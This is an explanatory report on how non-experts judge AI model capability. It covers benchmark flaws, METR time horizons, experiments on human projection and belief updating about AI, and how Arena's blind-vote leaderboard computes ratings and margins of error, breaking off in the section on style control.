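# How Laypeople Judge Which AI Model Is More Capable, and Why It Matters

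## What "more capable" means and how the public comes to a view

An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and writes an answer to whatever a user types (the prompt). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies release new models every few months and usually present each one as more capable than the last. Researchers check these claims with standardised tests, which most people never look at. People form a view by trying a chatbot themselves, comparing two answers on a website, or relying on what they see in the media. Those views shape what people expect of AI and sometimes how companies train the next model.

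Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether she can deduct the cost of a home office from her taxes. One replies with a page of friendly, well-organised explanation, the other with three curt lines. She can say which reply she liked, but unless she already knows the tax rules, she can't say which is right. Even if she looks the rules up, one question is little evidence of which model is more capable. Say model A gets 80% of tax questions right and model B gets 70%, and their mistakes are independent. On a single question, both will be right or both wrong 62% of the time, and she won't learn which is better. Only A will be right 24% of the time, and only B 14%. So when just one model is right, it will be the weaker one more than a third of the time.

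To settle which model is better at tax questions, an evaluator would need to test both under the same conditions on several hundred questions with known answers, chosen before anyone sees what the models write. With 500 questions, a ten-point gap is more than three times the standard error, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The result still wouldn't show which model is better at other tasks, such as fixing software.

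### Capability, preference and usefulness

Capability here means what a model can do correctly across a stated set of tasks, whether or not people enjoy its answers. Preference means which of two answers a person likes better, for any reason. Usefulness means what people get done with the model's help.

Test scores, readers' preferences and the results people get when working with a model can each favor a different model. For example, suppose a few hundred people have tax returns to file. Model A answers the most test questions correctly, but people who read the replies side by side mostly choose model B, which is reassuring and explains its terms. People working with model C file the most accurate returns. It gets fewer test questions right than A, but it asks about missing facts first, so its users don't forget a second job or a rented room. People who prefer B aren't mistaken, but it would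 be a mistake to report their preference as a finding about tax knowledge.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 243 programmers, most of them students, to work with one of seven models or with none, and gave them 35 minutes to finish as many coding tasks as they could. Models with better test scores made people more productive, though not in proportion to the scores. Signs of preference, such as how often programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, tracked how helpful they thought the model was but did not reliably track how well they did. Each participant used only one model, so this is indirect evidence about how people choose between two.

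### Who counts as a layperson

In this report, a layperson is anyone who does not test models systematically, even if they are an expert in something else. A tax lawyer, for example, is a layperson about AI but an excellent judge of answers about tax.

The people whose verdicts become public are unrepresentative of laypeople. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) is a website where visitors compare two unnamed models and vote. Its voters sought out a site for comparing chatbots, so many of them are presumably enthusiasts. The same is presumably true of people who publish "vibe checks", informal tests in which a user tries a model on chosen prompts and judges it by personal criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe checks, of whom 47% were AI experts, 47% were technical practitioners and 6% were non-technical. Recruitment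 through sites such as X and Reddit explains part of the skew, but vibe checks also circulate on those sites.

### Benchmarks and what goes wrong with them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used as a proxy for some ability. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one, and researchers treat the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The main advantage over asking people which answers they like is that a wrong answer earns no points, however appealing it is.

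A model's total score on a benchmark may not reflect the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists call the strength of that link construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest often can't tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. Benchmark names can also mislead. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) pointed to headlines announcing that computers read better than humans, after models beat human scores on a test that had "reading comprehension" in its title but covered only a very limited version of it.

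Test questions also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real fault in open-source software, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Much of this material is public, so models can be trained on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. The company also audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Leaks raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two effects may not cancel out.

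Then there is the ceiling. Once the leading models all score about the same near the top, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the statistical error of that gap to get R, and compute

S = exp(−R²)

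so that S comes close to 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation. The count leans on one setting, however. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. If five leaders spread from 80% to 77% on a 500-question test, S is 0.94, which is "very high" saturation. With all 500 questions counted, S falls to about 0.26, or "low". Their own check points the same way: switching the setting barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. "Nearly half" is therefore a soft figure, while the finding that older benchmarks saturate more is on firmer ground.

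### Indexes, time horizons, graders and trials

A composite index averages many benchmarks into one score, so the flaws of any single test affect the result less. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the widely cited Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the score.

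A model's overall score can hide large differences between its abilities. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall in figures that Sebastian Raschka collected, with 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. An office that gave knowledge work 70% of the weight and each of the other three categories 10% would score the same model at about 35. The benchmarks in the index also change between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks. The index also includes some preference judgments, because one component, worth 15%, partly depends on AI judges deciding which of two documents has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

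Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. A 45% on a hard test and a 90% on an easy one can't go on the same chart. The evaluation nonprofit METR gets around this by measuring tasks in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure: time human experts on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for its chance of success. In symbols,

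P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

People often misread this figure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) warned that, because the curve has only two parameters, a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter horizon at 80% reliability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier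 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger worry is that METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which METR calls "cleaner" than real jobs. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its internal work. The multiple is rough because it compares an extrapolation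 with a company's own figures for different tasks, but METR's caveats also suggest that horizons are shorter on real work.

Evaluators use experts to grade work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo, but expert grading is expensive and experts disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded programming coursework with a shared rubric. Their agreement was close to zero, and individuals contradicted themselves when they graded the same work again. They were grading students' work, but there is no obvious reason why graders would agree more about a chatbot's essay.

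Of these methods, only a controlled trial measures usefulness directly. Some people get the model, others don't, and researchers compare what the two groups achieve. Bean and colleagues (2026), whose trial appears in the revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024), gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The models did well alone, but people using them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, partly because they and the model exchanged incomplete information. But trials are slow and cover few tasks, and companies have often replaced the models by the time anyone reads the results.

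### Three lay routes to a verdict

Arena lets people compare models without seeing their brand names. A visitor types a prompt, reads two replies and picks one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. This is a fair test of how the replies read, but the voter won't know whether either is true unless she checks, and she can't see how the models would do on a task that takes hours.

People who test a model themselves learn how well it suits their own work, which they cannot learn from any benchmark. But the sample is tiny, and the tester usually knows which company made the model, so reputation can influence their judgement. Everyday prompts can also be too easy to show which model is more capable. If two models both answer all ten of someone's favourite questions correctly, that person can compare only their tone, speed and layout, even if one model is much better at harder work.

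Media demonstrations, such as launch videos, news reports and viral screenshots of blunders, show people feats and failures far outside their own use. Viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before the one on screen, or who chose it. Mitchell described how people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assume that the whole field is that much further along. Viral failures can lead to the opposite error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark based on the kinds of mistakes that spread on social media, selects questions that are simple to explain, easy for ordinary people and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. These qualities make a mistake worth posting but have little to do with how often a model fails.

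We can compare cases as different as a laboratory experiment and a product launch by asking four questions: what people saw, what they concluded, what measurements showed and what happened next. In one of Kelly and colleagues' items, for example, the model must count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Several companies' models get it wrong. Someone who sees only a screenshot of that mistake may well conclude that these models can't do what a child can.

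The screenshot showed a real weakness, but a narrower one than its viewer would guess. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of such questions correctly on a single try, while individual people managed 91% on the original version of each question. Kelly and colleagues then required sixteen correct answers in a row, from four tries at each of four closely related questions, and the five models' average fell to 85.8%. If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The failures therefore cluster on particular questions, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

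The effects of any one screenshot are usually impossible to trace. They are easier to trace when a company trains on its users' approval, or when investors sell shares and officials start citing a chatbot's popularity.

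## Experiments on guessing a model's abilities from a few answers

People who use a chatbot have to guess how well it will do one task from its answers on others, because nobody can try every question in advance. For example, someone who sees a chatbot miscount coffee mugs may stop trusting it with her household budget. Several research groups have run experiments on how people make these guesses and how often the guesses are wrong.

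### What one answer does to expectations

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, gave this kind of guessing a name. The human generalization function is the rule by which a person who has seen one answer changes their belief about how the model will do on another question. Write b(x | f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) for the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to a different question, x′. The change in belief is then

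Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Seeing a model answer a college physics question correctly may make someone more confident that it can do elementary maths, without changing their view of how well it knows Japanese literature.

To measure these changes, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Each person read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get it right. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains tasks meant to be difficult for language models. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

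For most randomly chosen pairs, the first answer didn't change people's beliefs about the second, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would. Over seven rounds, they showed participants more and more of those pairs. The raw data therefore exaggerate how often one answer affects beliefs about another. But people's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right.

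Wrong answers changed people's beliefs about a model more often than right ones did. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of a change in belief of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, and the survey responses had the same pattern. For example, people learn little about a model's grasp of chemistry when it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they start to doubt its chemistry if it gets that question wrong. This needn't be a bias, since anyone who expects a model to be right most of the time should find a mistake more informative than a success.

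### How a better model can do worse

These beliefs cause problems when people use them to decide what to ask. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model 2 answers every question in arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. Model 2 is at least as good as Model 1 on every possible question.

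Suppose someone tries both models and has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. She correctly works out that Model 1 can only do arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions, and gets 100 right answers. She sees Model 2 handle multivariable calculus and assumes, as she would with a student, that it can also do the easier kind. She gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right. Model 2 is the better model, but its accuracy on the questions she gave it is 67%, compared with 100% for Model 1.

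Model 2 still gave her twice as many right answers. Whether she is worse off with it depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a right answer gains her 1 point and a wrong one loses her c points, Model 1 gives her 100 points and Model 2 gives her 200 − 100c. She is worse off with the better model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as it often would with a tax return or a medicine dose.

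The researchers varied this cost when they compared eight real models. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be a person's confidence that it will. The score for that question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score is higher when people are confident and the model is right, or when they are doubtful and it is wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. Someone who cares α times as much about mistakes as about correct answers should use a model only when her confidence in it is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the score over 500 pairs of questions per model and scaled it so that perfect predictions would score 1.

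At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last with 0.466. At 99%, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. The ranking reverses because the two thresholds weight right and wrong answers differently. At 50% they count equally, so people's confidence earns credit more often when the model is right more often. At 99% the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong, and GPT-4's 0.379 means that people would have been a little over 60% confident about those. People see more correct answers from GPT-4, so they expect more of it, including on the questions it then gets wrong.

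The evidence for that last step is thin, though. The corresponding confidence for Alpaca is about 61%, and all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other at the 99% threshold. With 500 pairs per model, chance could easily produce gaps that small. The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's predictions, so nobody in the survey was judging GPT-4 by name. A safer conclusion is that people could not tell which questions any of these models would miss. One version of Llama 2, for example, correctly calculated an economic quantity but then failed a line of basic arithmetic. It also solved a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, survey participants who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

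Overconfidence can also do harm by leading people to put in less work themselves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects and gets an AI's help with each. If she judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises total output. If she overrates it, she cuts her own effort too much, and over some range a larger AI reduces total output. If she underrates it, output still grows, but more slowly. This is a theoretical result with no data on actual workers, but it leads to the same conclusion as the calculus example in a different way.

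### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people engage in "human projection", meaning they assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. For example, someone who knows that a model can do multivariable calculus might assume that it can also do single-variable calculus.

The first part describes how people judge each other. A person has some level of ability in a subject, each problem has some level of difficulty, and success becomes likelier with more ability and less difficulty. Suppose a teacher has a new student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student gets 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right. A weak student gets 80% and 20%. After seeing one answer, the teacher should update like this:

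| What the teacher sees | Chance of this from a strong student | Chance of this from a weak student | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on an easy problem | 96% | 80% | 55% |
| Wrong on an easy problem | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Right on a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Wrong on a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |

A teacher learns a lot about a student's ability when the student gets a hard question right or an easy one wrong. The teacher learns less from a correct answer to an easy question or a wrong answer to a hard one. These inferences are sensible when the student is human.

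The second part is the projection. People can tell how hard a problem is for a person, but they don't know how hard it is for an AI, so they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for AI)

When λ is 0, people do not project at all, and when λ is 1, they assume each problem is as hard for the AI as it is for them. The theory predicts that people will expect AI to do worse on problems that people find hard, and that they will interpret its successes and mistakes the way the teacher does. Both habits mislead people if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find the problems.

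To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed a subject where the two kinds of difficulty differed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured how many adults got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

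The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on particular problems. The average prediction was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But people expected about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too optimistic, and 65% on the hardest, which was too pessimistic. For every ten-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, their predictions for ChatGPT fell by about three points. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their predictions fell by six or seven points.

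The shallower slope for ChatGPT might mean that people project only partly, or that they think machines are better at maths. The second explanation has some support, because the most optimistic tenth of participants who predicted a person's answers had nearly the same slope as those who predicted ChatGPT's.

Participants also saw how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and could revise a prediction. In line with the theory, a success raised their confidence more when the problem was hard for people, by about 1.6 additional points for every ten points of difficulty. A mistake lowered their confidence less when the problem was hard, but this effect was roughly half as large, at about 0.8 points for every ten points of difficulty.

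### Handing over the work

The theory implies that people may not correct a bad first guess about an AI, even though they see many of its answers in a real job. Someone who fully projects and sees an AI beat people at hard problems concludes that it has more ability, so she expects it to beat them at easy problems too. She ends up giving the AI all of the work or none of it, even when splitting it would be best.

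Dreyfuss and Raux tested this prediction in an experiment. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to an AI or to a person, and after each choice they learned whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems were grade-school level, and people got 78% of these right and the AI 66%. The other half were high-school level, and people got 23% right and the AI again 66%. At the end, participants assigned ten problems of each type.

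For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Others had a "black box" with no human features. More participants gave all the work to Morgan (34%) than to the black box (15%), and fewer split the work correctly with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

These groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the first gap is roughly 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people also handed everything to the black box, but correct choices did not increase. The researchers attributed this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, and they labelled the two school levels in the later sample. There is therefore more evidence for the effect of a human-like presentation than for the claim that a neutral one improves decisions. Giving everything to the AI was also only a small mistake,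 since it yields 13.2 right answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for splitting the work correctly.

A field experiment looked at mistakes made in conversation by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that people have written or checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or advice on baby food. Both answers are useless to that parent, but a person could imagine making the first mistake.

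The researchers showed 905 parents and expecting parents three useful exchanges followed by two failures. Some saw understandable failures, and others saw strange ones that parents had rated as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable failures chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey.

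Dreyfuss and Raux regard the harsher reaction as a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers are very useful. Parents were certainly reacting to something other than usefulness. But their reaction could still be reasonable if they had never used Dewey and strange failures are more common in bad chatbots than in good ones. An experiment with a single chatbot can't test whether they are. The maths experiment gives stronger evidence of projection because the researchers could compare people's expectations with the model's actual results.

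### One general ability or several

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how far people carry an impression from one subject to another. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how well another person or an AI had done. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true scores.

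The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as the result of ability minus difficulty. They fitted one version with a single ability and another with a separate ability for each topic. The second version fitted better, so people noticed that an AI had strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together far more than another person's, even after seeing scores that contradicted this. Workers paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

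Workers also overestimated AI. Without feedback, they expected an AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. After 16 rounds of feedback, they still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Because the researchers had matched the AIs to people topic by topic, using different language models for different topics if necessary, the study measured what people expect from AI but not how uneven a real chatbot's abilities are.

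These results seem to conflict with the finding of Vafa and colleagues that seeing one answer usually doesn't change how people expect a model to do on an unrelated question. This may be because people had seen different amounts of evidence. They can easily ignore one correct answer about a sitcom when the next question is about arithmetic, but a series of scores gives them a general impression of the model.

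In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how such an impression carries over from one task to another. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, participants had ten trials per task. In each trial, they decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated the AI's chance of being right in future.

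Someone whose confidence was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with confidence three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to start afresh, but some carry-over seems reasonable, since a program that is good with grammar is probably better at planning travel than one that isn't. Within each task, however, people changed their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require, so their first impressions lasted longer than they should have.

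### A test with money at stake

The clearest challenge to projection comes from Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and recruited 577 US adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. Some participants saw mistakes only on the simplest diagrams, and others only on the most complex. Participants then wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool attempt them, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The rules gave participants reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth, so someone who thought the tool had about a 50% chance of success had reason to bid about 25 cents.

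Bids fell as people saw more mistakes, averaging 27 cents after one, 24 after three and 21 after five. The type of mistake made no significant difference. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25. Human projection predicts a gap in this direction, but the researchers had expected a clearer one.

This is a weak contradiction. The estimated gap is about as large as its standard error, so the data are consistent with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect of two extra mistakes. The experiment varied only the tool's mistakes, for which Dreyfuss and Raux had found the smaller effect, and left out impressive successes on hard problems. Participants also saw ten examples arranged by difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. Someone who learned that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex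 ones could bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, and the average bid would not show the difference.

Two other results in the same study do fit projection. In surveys before and after the task, people's expectations of AI's usefulness fell more after easy mistakes than after hard ones. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this second effect while exploring the data, so it needs to be tested again on new data. If it replicates, people may project less as they learn what AI is like. Or they may still project when they answer surveys, but not when they have money to lose.

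### Does human difficulty predict AI difficulty today?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far behind current models, so their scores in these experiments don't show what AI can do now. The experiments are evidence about human reasoning, which doesn't go out of date as quickly. Neither of the 2026 experiments is a direct replication, because one used a different kind of task and the other used scripted AI answers. But newer tests of models help show whether projection would still mislead anyone.

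How well human performance predicts a model's performance depends on whether people are predicting kinds of task or single questions. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models at judging and matching texts, across 19 combinations of task and language. Models tended to do well where people did, with a correlation of 0.47 for GPT-5. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives models cognitive tasks designed for children, also found that broadly the same tasks, out of six, were hard for people and models. Within a task, the match was weak. People were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. People found flat shapes easier to rotate mentally, while models did better with three-dimensional ones.

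*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found much the same with single questions. In most of the datasets it examined, how hard a question was for language models had little or no relation to how hard it was for people. So someone who uses human difficulty to judge a model will often be right about which kinds of work it can handle, but will do badly at guessing which questions it will get wrong.

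Even the rule about kinds of work has large exceptions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on them, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles, and the models generally did better on the ones that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed.

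The direction of the error has probably changed in school maths. A current model would presumably solve nearly all of the 414 TIMSS problems. Anyone who still expected it to fail a third of the hardest ones would now underrate it, with no overestimate on the easy ones to offset this. For tasks like loop counting, projection still makes people expect too much. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes in economic terms the general problem that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if people can't tell where it is reliable.

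### From one model to two

All of these experiments concern beliefs about one AI at a time. Choosing between two models is in one respect easier. If one model is strong and the other weak, and both answer the same question but only model A is right, the teacher's table gives the odds that A is the strong one. For an easy question, A's success favours "strong" by 96 to 80, or 1.2 to 1, and B's mistake favours "weak" by 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 6 to 1. For a hard question, the ratios are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, which also give odds of 6 to 1.

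The match is exact because the numbers in the table follow the simplest version of item response theory, in which the difficulty of a shared question always cancels out. In other versions, the difficulty would cancel only roughly. Still, someone who gives two models the same question and can check the answers is less likely to be misled by projection.

A layperson who has seen two models, A and B, attempt different problems can be misled by how hard those problems are for people. If A solved a hard problem in a launch video and B failed an easy one in a viral screenshot, the same table gives odds of 15 to 1 in favour of A. If A solved an easy problem and B failed a hard one, the odds are only 2.4 to 1. If the difficulty of a problem for people has no bearing on either model's results, the two cases are equally good evidence, and the odds differ only because she projects human difficulty onto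 the models.

People's impression of one model can also affect their opinion of the other. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. A bad answer from B might also lower someone's opinion of A, making the gap in ability between them look smaller than it is.

Even a fair comparison on one question is weak evidence of which model is more capable if the models succeed at different things. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, the six models tested overlapped only weakly in the puzzles they solved. GPT-5.5 solved nine puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved three, but of the five that involved counting faces, Fable 5 solved one and GPT-5.5 solved none. Someone who tried only the face-counting puzzle that Fable 5 solved would rank it above GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 did better on the whole test. If she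 also expects a model that is better at one task to be better at others, she may prefer Fable 5 for her tax questions.

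## The Arena leaderboard: what millions of blind votes measure

Trying one puzzle on two models is weak evidence of which is more capable, but a website that collects millions of comparisons can at least rule out luck. Arena is the best-known such site. In December 2023, seven months after its launch, it had about 130,000 votes on 45 models, according to Slashdot's *Which AI Model Provides the 'Best' Answers?*, which quotes the technology site Ars Technica. By 22 November 2026, its text board alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). The text board covers ordinary written conversation, and Arena has separate boards for web development, images, search and other uses.

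Voters only report which of two answers they liked better, but people often treat the order on the text leaderboard as a ranking of the models themselves. MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a bank's note to its clients, reprinted it as "Global AI LM Rankings". Prediction markets pay out on which company comes first, and AI companies test unreleased versions of their models on the site.

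### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena asks a question, such as how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and sees replies from two randomly chosen models side by side without names. She can choose either reply, call it a tie or mark both as bad, and she sees which models wrote them only after she votes. If a reply reveals its model's name, Arena throws out the vote.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several other filters. Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering (less than 4%), and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. None of these filters checks whether the winning reply was correct, so a vote for wrong advice can still count.

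The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one rating and looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If A and B are the ratings of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes in matchups between them. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64%, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change these expected shares.

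Voters rarely or never compare most pairs of the 427 models, so the formula estimates those results from votes on other pairs. Say model X wins 60 of 100 votes against Y, and Y wins 60 of 100 against Z. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70.4 points, so X is rated 141 points above Z and should win 69% of votes against it. This works if one number is enough to describe a model. If X is good at recipes and bad at law, its rating depends on how many visitors ask about each, and the predicted 69% may be wrong for both subjects.

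### Margins of error and ties

A rating's margin of error depends mainly on the number of votes. When models are closely matched, the usual 95% interval is roughly 680/√n points either side, where n is the number of votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader of the text board for 16–22 November, with 1527 ± 10 from 4,262 votes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had 1503 ± 3 from 84,188. Margins are much wider on smaller boards. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 had 1495 ± 27 from 635 votes on the French board of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and shared first place with a Claude model rated 13 points lower.

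Arena treats models as tied when their intervals overlap. This rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the models is probably real. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a margin of ± 10, was 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, with a margin of ± 5. The margin on the gap is about √(10² + 5²), or 11 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Carbon was 14 points ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, which had a margin of ± 9. Their intervals also overlap, but the margin on the gap is 13.5 points, just under the 14-point lead, so that lead is probably real.

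Lower down, the order means very little, because only two points separated seventh place from tenth. IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, seventh and Opus 4.6 eighth, while Arena's own page listed them in the opposite order.

A new model's first rating is less reliable because it comes from few votes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the front-end board, where models build websites, in first place in early September, and IT之家 reported its rating as 1797 ± 24 from 1,199 votes. By late November it had 9,391 votes and a rating of 1764 ± 8. Claude Fable 5.1 entered second with 1762 and had fallen to 1742 by 16 November. Qwen 3.8 Max, which was already on the board, stayed at 1670. A model that tops the board after a thousand votes has probably had some luck, and its rating tends to fall as it gets more votes. GPT-6 Astra's fall of 33 points is a bit more than luck would usually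 explain, so early voters may also have differed from later ones.

A rating's margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the votes. If most voters preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, more votes would make the rating more precise but no better at showing which model was right.

### Adjusting for style

Long replies with headings and bullet points tend to win votes. Style control is Arena's attempt to estimate what the ratings would be with length and formatting held equal. It adds a term to the formula:

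P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A − s)/400))

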